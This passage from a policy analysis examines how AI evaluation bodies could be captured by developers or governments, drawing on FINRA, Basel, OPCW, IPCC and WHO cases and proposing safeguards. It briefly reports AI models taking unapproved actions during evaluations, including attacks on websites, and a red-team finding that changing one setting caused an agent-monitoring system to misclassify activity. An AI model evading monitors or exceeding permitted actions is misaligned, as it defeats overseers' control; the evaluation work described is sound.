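Newer research covers more cases but has a similar weakness. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common were narratives, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and attempts to avoid or reinterpret existing laws.

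Journalists can easily quote a chief executive who complains about red tape, but they rarely see an evaluator soften the wording of a report to keep a contract. The count is therefore better evidence of what companies do in public than of which tactics work. Neither study compares a body's decisions before and after developers tried to influence it, as Carpenter and Moss would want.

### A standards body run by developers

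Three developers now plan to set up a body of their own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

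Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. The companies had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

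As of early December 2026 the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a board or a budget. Hassabis wrote in July that the funding would "likely mostly come from industry". The working group considered Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar for chief executive. Krishnan had worked on technology policy under Trump, and Prabhakar under Biden. The group's shortlist for chair included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. The group had not yet approached everyone on its lists.

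Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser to the industry's standards body, already advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing centre, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He would bring rare expertise, but he could end up advising both the government's testers and the standards body while helping to govern a developer.

The comparison with FINRA leaves out much of what makes FINRA work.

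| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most rules and can overturn penalties | None planned |
| Membership | The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join | Undecided |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the industry | Not set out |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Not announced |
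| Funding | Mostly fees from member firms | Probably mostly industry |

The Standards Authority would probably resemble FINRA most in its funding, the feature that worries critics. But a developer that disliked the Authority's verdict might be able to leave, whereas a broker that FINRA expels can't simply continue doing business.

Supporters still have a reasonable case for the authority, which would write rules for reporting incidents, support outside tests before release and set qualifications for auditors. The companies that signed the White House accord need auditors within weeks, and common qualifications might stop them from shopping around for the most lenient auditor. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. A well-funded industry body could hire people and buy computing power that governments can't afford. The founders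 are rivals, so Google's representatives would have little reason to overlook a fault in an OpenAI model.

But rivals can go easy on each other if each expects the same treatment in return. They also share an interest in a standard they already meet. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees predicted in 2024 that large companies would want their existing practices written into law, because this would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

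The authority would also choose the benchmarks that determine which models need testing. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the first round is not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open models, although it could reach them later. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to these developers. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. As a smaller competitor, he has an interest in making this accusation, but Stigler's theory predicts the kind of behaviour he describes.

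Government oversight would help, but it can fail. FINRA and the SEC both failed to stop Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known investment fraud and had been a prominent figure in FINRA's predecessor. The bigger risk with the Standards Authority is that it becomes the fallback. If governments later disagree about a joint test, the industry's test would remain in use, and a government could reasonably accept one that was only slightly stricter. How much this matters would depend on how strict the industry's test was. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that such a body's effectiveness would depend on design choices already under way.

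### The dispute over bank rules

Researchers have argued for years about whether banks captured the Basel Committee, an international body rather like the International Network. The committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, writes standards that have no legal force until governments adopt them. Its Basel II accord of 2004 dealt with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. With their supervisors' approval, large banks could use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were, and thus how much capital they needed. A developer that tests its own model under an institute's supervision would have much the same privilege.

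Ranjit Lall argued in *From Failure to Failure* (2012) that the largest international banks had captured the process. They knew more than the regulators about their own risk models and reached the regulators early, before smaller banks and other groups had much chance to object. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, was pressing for the use of banks' own models before the Committee published its first proposal in 1999. Groups that joined later were arguing about the details of a plan that already suited the large banks.

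Kevin Young disagreed in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012), published in the same journal issue. Using archives and interviews, he found that the banks lobbying the Committee had plenty of access but often failed to turn it into influence. The history of the accord supports this. The Committee refused to let banks use full models of credit risk across their whole portfolios, and it added a capital charge, opposed by much of the industry, for risks such as fraud and computer failure.

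Lall and Young disagree partly because they look for different things. Lall compares the accord with what the Committee set out to achieve and asks who gained. Young traces what happened when banks made particular requests. Banks that won only two of ten requests would look weak in a study of requests, but powerful in a study of outcomes if one of those two was worth more than the eight they lost combined. The right to use their own models was worth a great deal. In a trial calculation published in 2005, total required capital at 26 American banks fell by about 15 per cent. American regulators then delayed the rules and limited how far capital could fall, so the banks' victory was incomplete.

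A bank that informally persuades a regulator before the first draft doesn't need to request anything later, so the written record of consultations will understate its influence. But some supervisors had their own reasons to prefer the banks' models, because the older rules treated loans to safe and risky companies alike. If those supervisors had already made up their minds, the early meetings may have changed very little, and Lall's approach would overstate the banks' influence.

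Lall's account seems more persuasive about the decision to use banks' own models, and Young's about much of what followed. For AI evaluation, this suggests watching the period before a first draft most closely. To find out later whether developers captured the Standards Authority, researchers would need to know what its technical staff considered a good test before they met the companies. But the companies started the working group themselves, so the staff may never have formed a view before meeting them.

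## How states and funders can capture the body

Governments may set up a technical body to challenge AI developers and then put pressure on it themselves. A government that can't win a vote on a test method may still be able to replace the director, lend the body sympathetic staff, talk privately to its managers or pay only for the work it likes. AI bodies are too new to have much of a record, so most of the evidence comes from organisations that deal with weapons, climate, finance and health.

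### Dismissing the chief weapons inspector

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects military sites and chemical plants under a treaty that took effect in 1997. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was its first Director-General. In May 2000 the member states reappointed him by acclamation, a year early, to serve until May 2005. On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked him to resign.

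Bustani refused, and the United States proposed a no-confidence motion in the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records 17 votes for the motion, 5 against and 18 abstentions. The motion failed because it needed 28 votes, two-thirds of the Council's members. The United States then called a special session of all the treaty's members. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

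The voting rules helped, because an abstention had the same effect as a no vote in the Council but didn't count in the full conference. The 48 governments were 87 per cent of those that voted for or against, but only a third of the treaty's 145 members.

The United States accused Bustani of mismanaging money, demoralising his staff and taking on work outside the OPCW's remit. He had offered inspectors to the UN agencies dealing with Iraq, despite objections from member states. Brugger (2002), in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*, reports that the organisation could afford only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year. Bustani replied that the United States had imposed an inadequate budget, and he believed that Washington wanted someone more obedient. The United States paid 22 per cent of the budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that it had implicitly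 threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed.

Some of the complaints may have been fair. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) quotes Trevor Findlay, who ran a London research centre on verification. He called the American campaign ham-fisted and partly blamed unpaid American dues for the OPCW's troubles, but he thought the organisation's management and transparency left "a lot to be desired".

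Bustani took his case to the tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations. In July 2003 it ruled that his dismissal was unlawful because the member states had given "extremely vague" reasons and he had no chance to defend himself before an impartial body. The judges accepted that governments might dismiss a director for grave misconduct after a fair hearing, but said that letting them do so whenever they liked would expose officials to political pressure. The OPCW had to pay him the salary he would have earned until 2005, with some deductions, and €50,000 for the injury to him.

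The judges found enough grounds to overturn Bustani's dismissal without examining his argument that the United States had secured it with threats about money, so the ruling doesn't establish that it did. He didn't return to his job, because the ruling came almost 15 months after the vote and he hadn't asked to be reinstated. *Casenote*, a legal commentary on the judgment, calls it a "vexed question" whether courts should review the decisions of an organisation's political bodies at all.

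### Robert Watson and the ExxonMobil memo

Three days before Bustani's dismissal, governments voted Robert Watson out as chair of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. Watson, an atmospheric chemist who was chief scientist of the World Bank, had spoken out about the dangers of burning fossil fuels. His term was ending, so the Bush administration didn't need to have him dismissed. It declined to renominate him and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist. Pachauri got 76 votes, Watson 49 and a late Brazilian candidate 7, according to CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel*.

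Fourteen months earlier, on 6 February 2001, ExxonMobil lobbyist Randy Randol had faxed the White House a memo titled *Global Climate Science-Issues for 2001*. It asked whether Watson could "be replaced now at the request of the U.S." and proposed new people for the American delegation and a delay to the IPCC's next report. According to The Independent's *'Boycott Esso' call over attempt to oust green expert*, ExxonMobil later said that an outsider had written the memo, that Randol had only passed it on, and that the company had no view on Watson's role. Randol's cover note weakens that defence a little, because in it he promised to call to discuss the recommendations about the delegation.

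The memo proves that an oil company's lobbyist suggested replacing Watson to the White House, but not that the White House acted on his suggestion. In *Dispute Arises Over a Push to Change Climate Panel* (Revkin, 2002), officials said the memo had no bearing on their decision. They would be expected to deny it, but the administration also had its own motives. IPCC delegates said in Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002) that backing Pachauri improved relations with India and let Washington claim to support developing countries. They thought the most important reason was that the IPCC would have less influence in American politics without an American chair.

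The outcome of the memo's other requests is a partial test of its influence. It asked for the IPCC's meetings in April and September 2001 to be postponed, but both went ahead on schedule. It also suggested borrowing Harlan Watson, a congressional aide, for the American team, and in April 2002 he led the delegation that voted against Robert Watson. But the memo mentions that someone had already recommended Harlan Watson for a senior job at the State Department, so he might have joined the team anyway. A document that US Congress (2021) published for a hearing states that the company "persuaded the White House" to block Robert Watson, but the evidence supports only the claim that its lobbyist tried.

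The United States couldn't have removed Watson as IPCC chair on its own. He would have finished ahead only if 14 of Pachauri's supporters had switched to him. Most industrialised countries backed Watson, while developing countries wanted a chair from among themselves. Watson said most countries had "thought it was time for a change", according to BBC News' *Climate scientist ousted* (2002). If the aim was to soften the IPCC's findings, it failed, as the IPCC under Pachauri called the warming of the climate "unequivocal" in 2007.

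### Lending staff and competing for posts

A government can influence a body's daily work without replacing its director. One way is secondment, the loan of staff who remain on the government's payroll. An official on a two-year loan knows that her own ministry will decide her next promotion, so she has a reason to favor its interests even without instructions.

The UN Special Commission, which looked for Iraq's banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, relied heavily on inspectors lent by governments. Barton Gellman's *U.S. Spied on Iraqi Military Via U.N.* (Washington Post, 1999) reported that American intelligence had used the inspection teams as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the Commission's knowledge. Later that year the Security Council replaced the Commission with an agency that employed its own staff. A joint AI testing team could face a similar problem if a tester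 lent by one government saw confidential details of another country's models, or weaknesses that her own intelligence service could exploit.

When one government gains influence over the body, others have a reason to seek it too. *Unilateral Influence on International Bureaucrats* (Urpelainen, 2012) analyses this as a contest in which states reward or punish officials to get the decisions they want. The contest uses up resources, and some states may refuse to delegate anything because they expect others to have too much influence.

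A simpler contest than Urpelainen's shows how this could happen. Suppose two governments each value control of a testing body's work plan at $12 million, and each one's chance of getting it equals its share of the total lobbying effort. If effort costs both the same, each does best to spend $3 million. Each then has an even chance of control, the same as if neither had lobbied, so the money is wasted. Now suppose one government already has people inside the body and can lobby at a third of the cost. Each then spends $2.25 million, and the weaker government wins one time in four. Its average gain is $3 million, or $0.75 million after lobbying costs, so a membership fee of $1 million would be enough to keep it from joining.

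Governments can monitor each other as well as the body's staff. *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners* compares the European Commission to a coalition government, in which parties use junior ministers and parliamentary scrutiny to check that their partners keep to their agreement. An AI testing body could likewise pair a division head from one country with a deputy from another.

Not every national of a powerful state should be treated as that state's agent. Michal Parízek's *Control, Soft Information, and the Politics of International Organizations Staffing* (2017) points out that staff also bring knowledge. Many organisations reserve most posts for the richest and most powerful countries, which gives those countries some control. But an organisation that works mainly in poor countries needs staff who understand local conditions, and it loses that knowledge if it follows the quotas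 strictly. Apart from fairness, a body testing models for fraud in Kiswahili has a practical reason to hire Kenyans.

National power doesn't fully explain who gets the top jobs. Over six decades, the most overrepresented countries in the UN Secretariat's senior posts were small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries. Counting officials' nationalities also doesn't show which of them take instructions from their governments.

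### Control that appears only in a crisis

Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) argues that formal rules govern an international institution's ordinary business and give weaker states a real say. When the strongest state thinks its important interests are at stake, it bypasses those rules through private contacts with managers and staff. In Stone's account, weaker states tolerate this because they would rather have the strongest state in the institution than outside it, and because it usually does not interfere.

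Much of Stone's evidence concerns the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. The United States has about 17 per cent of the votes. That share lets it block the few decisions that need an 85 per cent majority, but not dictate the terms of a loan. In late 1997 South Korea was running out of foreign currency and asked the IMF for help. Paul Blustein's *The Chastening* (2001) describes how David Lipton, a senior US Treasury official, flew to Seoul and stayed in the same hotel as the IMF's negotiators while they worked out the terms. The Treasury wanted Korea to open its financial markets further to foreigners, and the final programme included such measures.

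Some IMF staff wanted many of the same reforms, so Lipton's presence doesn't show how much he changed. But if Stone is right, researchers who look at an average year will underestimate American influence. If an AI testing body issued 50 reports a year and one government interfered with only one, a study of all the reports would find the body 98 per cent independent, even if that report covered the most dangerous model of the year.

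### Paying only for some of the work

Donors can redirect an organisation's work without changing its rules or staff. Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods called this "Trojan multilateralism" in a 2013 article of that name about global health. A government that earmarks its money to the World Health Organization (WHO) for one disease is paying for its own programme while appearing to support a collective institution.

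The WHO came to depend heavily on voluntary contributions given for particular purposes. By 2020–21, these made up most of its funding, and members' compulsory dues covered about 16 per cent of its approved budget. The Gates Foundation, a private charity, became one of the largest donors and gave much of its money for polio. In *Reforming the World Health Organization* (2011), Sridhar and Lawrence Gostin reported that about 60 per cent of the voluntary money went to infectious diseases and about 4 per cent to conditions such as heart disease and cancer, which cause most deaths worldwide.

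This doesn't prove that donors overrode the members. Infectious diseases kill many children and cross borders, and the members themselves had made the eradication of polio a goal in 1988. Earmarks change how the total budget is divided only if they exceed what the members would have spent on that purpose anyway. Suppose an AI testing body has $50 million, and its members want to spend half on cyberattacks and half on other risks. If donors earmark $20 million for cyberattacks, the members can add $5 million from the general budget and get the split they wanted. If donors earmark $40 million, the other risks get at most $10 million, whatever the members decide.

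A body funded by several governments and foundations is therefore less likely to be captured if their interests differ than if they all care about the same risk. The UN Panel, which also relies on donations, has named its donors but not the amounts they gave, so outsiders can't do this calculation for it.

In 2022 the WHO's members agreed to aim for dues that cover half of its core budget by 2030–31. That would make it harder for a donor to choose what the WHO works on, but large contributors could still threaten to leave. The United States, long the biggest contributor, left in January 2026. The members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the WHO had first proposed.

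### The American block on British testing

Britain's AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr, and no other government testing body spends as much on evaluating frontier models. But it still depends on others for access to the models, and in 2026 the American government interfered with foreign access twice, in different ways.

| 2026 | American action | Legal basis | Known effect |
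|---|---|---|---|
| June | Barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | Export controls | Anthropic took both models offline for everyone |
| September | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US authorities had tested them | None cited | AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| October | Let AISI test new models again | None cited | AISI began testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

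On 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign person, anywhere in the world, to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The department had learned of a way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. According to the University of Surrey, Anthropic switched both models off because it couldn't separate foreign from domestic users at short notice. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU had been offered Mythos after weeks of negotiations and lost it only days later. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. The Record calls the episode the first known use of export controls to withdraw AI software from the public.

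The September block was less formal. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US authorities test new models first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

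A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. He added that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. No report of the request mentions a statute. The companies could in theory have refused, but they would have risked angering a government that had forced one of them to withdraw two products three months earlier.

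AISI lost early access to one model, but it isn't clear whether it lost access to others. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. He also wrote that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic hadn't singled Britain out. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched further models on 22 September, and neither has said whether AISI had early access to them.

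Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI would again be able to test the newest models before release. The Telegraph credited the reversal to his lobbying. Neither government seems to have published any terms, so AISI may have no more right to the next model than it had to Mythos 5.1. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan said that a country relying on "someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

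### Two home governments and one host

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so an international testing body would depend on the US and Chinese governments for its most important evidence, whatever its voting rules were. If twenty other governments signed a treaty giving the body a right to test, they could enforce it against companies in their own markets, but they couldn't compel an American laboratory to hand over a model that the US government had told it to keep in the country. Less is publicly known about how China would treat such a request. The body could test publicly downloadable models without either government's permission, but these may not be the ones that worry its members most.

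Whoever controls a body's access to models can distort its findings, even if every test is honest. Suppose developers build ten new models in a year, and three of them have a serious cyber capability. If the developers' home government holds back two of those three, the body will find the capability in one of eight models, or 12.5 per cent, when the true figure is 30 per cent. The government may have a good reason for holding them back, such as fixing its own systems first, but readers of the body's annual report would still underestimate how common the capability is.

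Britain's two roles, coordinating the International Network and hosting the International AI Safety Report, create a second dependence. Its advantages as a host include money and experienced testers, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that it has no major developer of its own to protect (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company). But a dispute between London and Washington, or a cut to one institute's budget, could disrupt both projects at once. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, lists resistance to such single points of failure among the requirements for a resilient institution.

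The host also has interests. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" on AI and to make the subject the focus of its G20 presidency. He needs American cooperation for that. When news of the block broke, British officials played it down, and ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. This is normal diplomacy for a government, but it is awkward for the Network's coordinator because other members might want to know which recent models the people drafting their guidance have been unable to test.

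A host can also change the purpose of its institute, and the staff who do the international work may have to adjust that work to match. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that both the British and the American institutes have moved from "safety" towards "security". There is no public evidence that Britain has skewed the Network's guidance or the Safety Report to serve its own interests or Washington's, and the scientist who chairs the report has full editorial control.

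### Why states may be right to want control

States have a legitimate claim to control a body that tests dangerous technology, because they pay for it and because elected governments, unlike the body's staff, answer to voters if something goes wrong. The American demand to see models first also had some justification. A model that finds weaknesses in American power grids or hospitals becomes more dangerous as more people have access to it, and every additional tester is another place from which it could leak or escape. In August, AISI announced that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unapproved actions during evaluations, including attacks on websites.

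Powerful states may also stay away from a body they can't steer. A testing body without the United States would be free of American pressure but might have no early access to most frontier models. Stone argues that keeping such a state inside requires allowing it some informal influence. The OPCW's history gives this view some support. The organisation survived Bustani's removal, the United States promised to speed up payment of its arrears, and the OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013. The WHO is a counterexample, since the United States left despite decades of influence as its largest contributor.

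Some control by member governments is legitimate, such as openly agreeing on a body's priorities or dismissing a director for stated reasons after a fair hearing. When one government gets its way by threatening to withhold money or models, the others can't easily tell whether it is protecting its security or an American company's reputation. The September request falls between these cases. Washington gave a plausible reason, but only after a leak and through an unnamed official. It broke no promise to the Network, which had never obtained one, and Britain's own access rested on voluntary agreements with the companies.

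## Safeguards, what they protect against and what they cost

Most safeguards are commitments that a body's members make in advance about who may dismiss the director, who pays the testers and what happens when a developer refuses to hand over a model. Each safeguard closes one route to capture, but anyone seeking influence can try another. For example, strict rules about shareholdings do little to protect a body that still needs a developer's goodwill to get next year's model.

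### People: appointments, terms and interests

If governments nominate candidates, scientists choose among them, and governments can reject the choice, neither group can fill a post alone. Morse and colleagues wanted the UN Secretary-General to draw up a slate of experts for a council of states to approve. But whoever compiles such a slate has most of the power, as happened with the UN Panel, whose slate had 40 names for 40 seats. A slate of 60 names would let governments choose among candidates, but they might well use that choice to bargain over nationalities.

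Fixed terms protect members from a government that is temporarily unhappy with them, and staggered terms slow a takeover. If a board has nine members with six-year terms, and three seats come up every two years, a coalition that gains control of appointments can fill three seats in the next round but must wait two more years for a majority. If all nine terms ended together, it could replace the whole board at once. The coalition could also block appointments until the board has too few members to work, as the United States did to the appeals body of the World Trade Organization, which lost its quorum in December 2019. A rule that members stay until their successors take office would prevent this, but it would keep some members too long.

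A chair who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever decides on it, a weakness shown by Robert Watson's failed bid for a second term as chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A single, longer term removes that reason, but the body then loses good people just when they have learned the job.

A rule that allows dismissal only for misconduct would have helped José Bustani more if he could have enforced it before governments voted him out of the chemical weapons organisation. Outsiders should therefore hear a director's case before governments vote. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes another protection, used at the Oversight Board that hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts, where a separate group of trustees must consent before anyone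 can end a member's contract. Protection from dismissal depends on the budget rules, because governments that can't dismiss a director can still withhold her funding. It also keeps a mediocre director in office until her term ends.

The climate panel, the IPCC, shows how quickly a body can tighten its rules on interests. In 2010 it had no conflict-of-interest policy, although its parent agencies did, according to Lincoln Daily News (2010). Its chair, Rajendra Pachauri, had advised green energy companies and sat on their boards. He said he had given away the money they paid him and had been cleared of any conflict. In March that year he and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, for an independent review. The council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), published at the end of August, called for a policy covering all the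 panel's leaders, authors, reviewers and staff, as the research institute IISD reported. It also recommended limiting the chair and the heads of the working groups to one assessment.

The IPCC took up the recommendations in October 2010, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy the following May, and adopted the procedures for applying it in November 2011, less than 15 months after the review. A committee now decides difficult cases. According to the IPCC, it consists of the elected members of the panel's executive committee and two legal experts from the parent agencies. Members must withdraw from cases about themselves, people with whom they share a substantial business interest, and close professional contacts. But the committee's published working methods make its work confidential (IPCC, 2018).

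Confidentiality probably makes scientists more candid about their shares and consulting fees, but it also means outsiders have to trust a committee made up mostly of the panel's own leaders. The new rules made it harder to hide an interest from colleagues, but an interest that colleagues think harmless can still influence a report. The decisions show that a large scientific panel can adopt such rules, but not whether any finding changed as a result. The UN Panel doesn't seem to have adopted comparable rules, since it has published neither its members' declarations nor any rules for stepping aside.

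Limits on shareholding are stricter than disclosure rules. In 2025 Stosz and colleagues wrote AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators of AI. Their guidance, as Kalkar and colleagues summarise it, is that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member directly hold shares. This would still allow someone with shares in Anthropic to test an OpenAI model, and they could profit if it failed. A stricter rule would also cover shares in rivals, but it would exclude more people.

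Limits on job moves can protect a developer's secrets or discourage testers from favouring a future employer. To protect secrets, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests a waiting period before evaluators can join a developer's competitors. That would not stop a tester from going easy on a company that she hopes will hire her. American banking law addresses this second problem by barring certain senior examiners, for one year, from taking paid work from a bank they examined. A tester could get round such a rule by joining an investor or a consultancy, or by agreeing informally on a job that starts a year later. The body would probably have to pay people while they waited, or it would struggle to hire them.

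### Money: separating the payer from the evaluator

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a common fund so that evaluators would not depend on repeat business. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Three companies that each spent $60 billion would contribute $90 million in total, comparable to the £66 million budget of Britain's AISI. But Koivula and Tlaie wanted the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, to start the fund. Without a law requiring contributions, a company that disliked an assessment could stop paying. It could also reduce its contribution by classifying a new data centre as mainly for its search engine.

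Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory. They write about independent verification organisations, groups of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. One authority would license these organisations and inspect their work. A separately governed fund manager inside that authority would collect fees from companies and assign the evaluators.

Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan stating the question, the methods and the access they needed. An allocation committee would oversee the choice among competent bids and could rotate the work if several evaluators qualified. The company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but it couldn't choose its own evaluator.

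The fund would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the evaluators found. This rules out a bonus for leniency, but also the reward for each proven danger that might keep an evaluator honest in Laffont and Tirole's model. Evaluators would have no financial reason to exaggerate dangers, but they would also have none to spend an extra week looking for them. Some of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. An evaluator who knows that somebody else may repeat her test has a good reason to do it properly, so the reserve could improve testing a lot for its cost.

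The precedents mostly concern collecting the money. Kalkar and colleagues cite the US board that oversees auditors. Companies have to fund the board by law, but they still hire their own auditors. Drug companies pay fees that fund the American regulator's review of new medicines. Congress has to renew those fees every five years, and the regulator negotiates with the industry before each renewal. Britain's financial regulator offers the best precedent for assigning evaluators, since it can appoint an outside expert to review a firm and make the firm pay, but it doesn't use a common fund. A compulsory fund that assigns AI evaluators would be new. Kalkar and all three colleagues also work for organisations that could benefit from one, including Humane Intelligence, which evaluates AI systems.

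Legislators have so far adopted only partial safeguards. A law that Illinois adopted in July requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, but lets them choose the auditor. California's new law lets verification organisations apply to the state for official status, but does not require developers to use one.

Governments' money needs different rules, because a donor can redirect a body's work by earmarking and a large contributor can threaten to leave. Multi-year core budgets and a reserve reduce both risks. If one government pays 22 per cent of a $10 million annual budget, its departure leaves a gap of $2.2 million a year. A $5 million reserve would cover that gap for more than two years, long enough to find other money. But governments dislike leaving money idle and may raid the reserve in a bad year.

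### Access: models, computers and the right to publish

AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for a credible outside test. Evaluators need at least open-ended use of the model, and ideally access to its internal workings as well. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and control over their methods and the presentation of their results. The Forum is a group of evaluators whose founders include METR, RAND and SecureBio. The European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

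SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, describes how it applies AEF-1. It asks for versions of a model without safety filters and discloses in its public report any access that was too limited for a sound judgement. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a result because it looks bad. If SecureBio redacts anything, it indicates whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It accepts payment from developers for some tests, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result, and it discloses the payment. As SecureBio applies it, AEF-1 therefore limits developers' control over the text of a report more than it reduces the evaluator's incentive to please them in order to win another contract.

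Adan and colleagues point out that the standard also helps only those who already have some access. In the twelve AI evaluation projects they examined in Africa, evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computers, money or models never had more than partial independence. A body with members as different as Kenya and Britain needs to combine the right to see models with a right to use computers.

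Charnock and colleagues propose a stronger form of access, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer's offices. They would see what employees doing similar work can see, and the developer would have to give a specific reason each time it refused access. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, which was then much less likely to be monitored. Someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would probably have missed this.

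The second trial, after the Hugging Face break-in, went less smoothly. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, but they couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to some of the data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Both trials are useful evidence that evaluators working inside a developer can find things, but weak evidence about independence, because the developers had agreed to the trials.

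A developer can undermine a right of access by delaying or by calling everything confidential. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. The developer could then wait to see the findings and publish only favorable ones. Kalkar and colleagues want a neutral arbitrator to decide disputes over access. They would also accept "insufficient evidence" as a proper result, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding what the evaluators needed. Allowing that result costs almost nothing and doesn't require a law.

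These safeguards don't bind a developer's home government. Members of a joint body could promise not to block one another's tests without giving reasons, but the promise would cover only the governments that made it. The body could still publish a list of the models it asked for and didn't get, so that readers of its annual report would know what was missing.

### Drafting: reasons, rivals and expiry dates

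Published drafts and comments let outsiders connect a change to the person who asked for it, as campaigners did with the EU's Code. The drafters should also give a reason when they reject a comment, much as IPCC authors have to respond to each one they receive. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to decisions about releasing AI systems. Anyone who overrides a warning would have to answer it in writing. The paper also treats the number of decisions that changed after a challenge as more informative than the number of challenges. A secretariat could publish that number for each group of commenters. If half of developers' comments changed the text but only a twentieth of consumer groups' comments did, somebody should find out why, although developers may simply have sent better comments.

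A duty to answer every comment invites the floods of comments that American agencies face. At 15 minutes each, 4,000 comments take 1,000 hours to answer, more than half of one person's working year. The secretariat can reduce this work by answering each argument once, however many people make it, and by capping the length of submissions. A developer can also make its case in private meetings before the first draft exists, so the secretariat needs to publish minutes of those meetings too.

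A second drafting team makes it harder for the first to present its own preference as the only option. Judging by the setter model, this works only if the second team wants something different, so it should have different funders and come from a different institute. A second complete draft would roughly double the cost of writing. To save money, the second team could redo only the tasks and scoring rules, which governments find hardest to change themselves.

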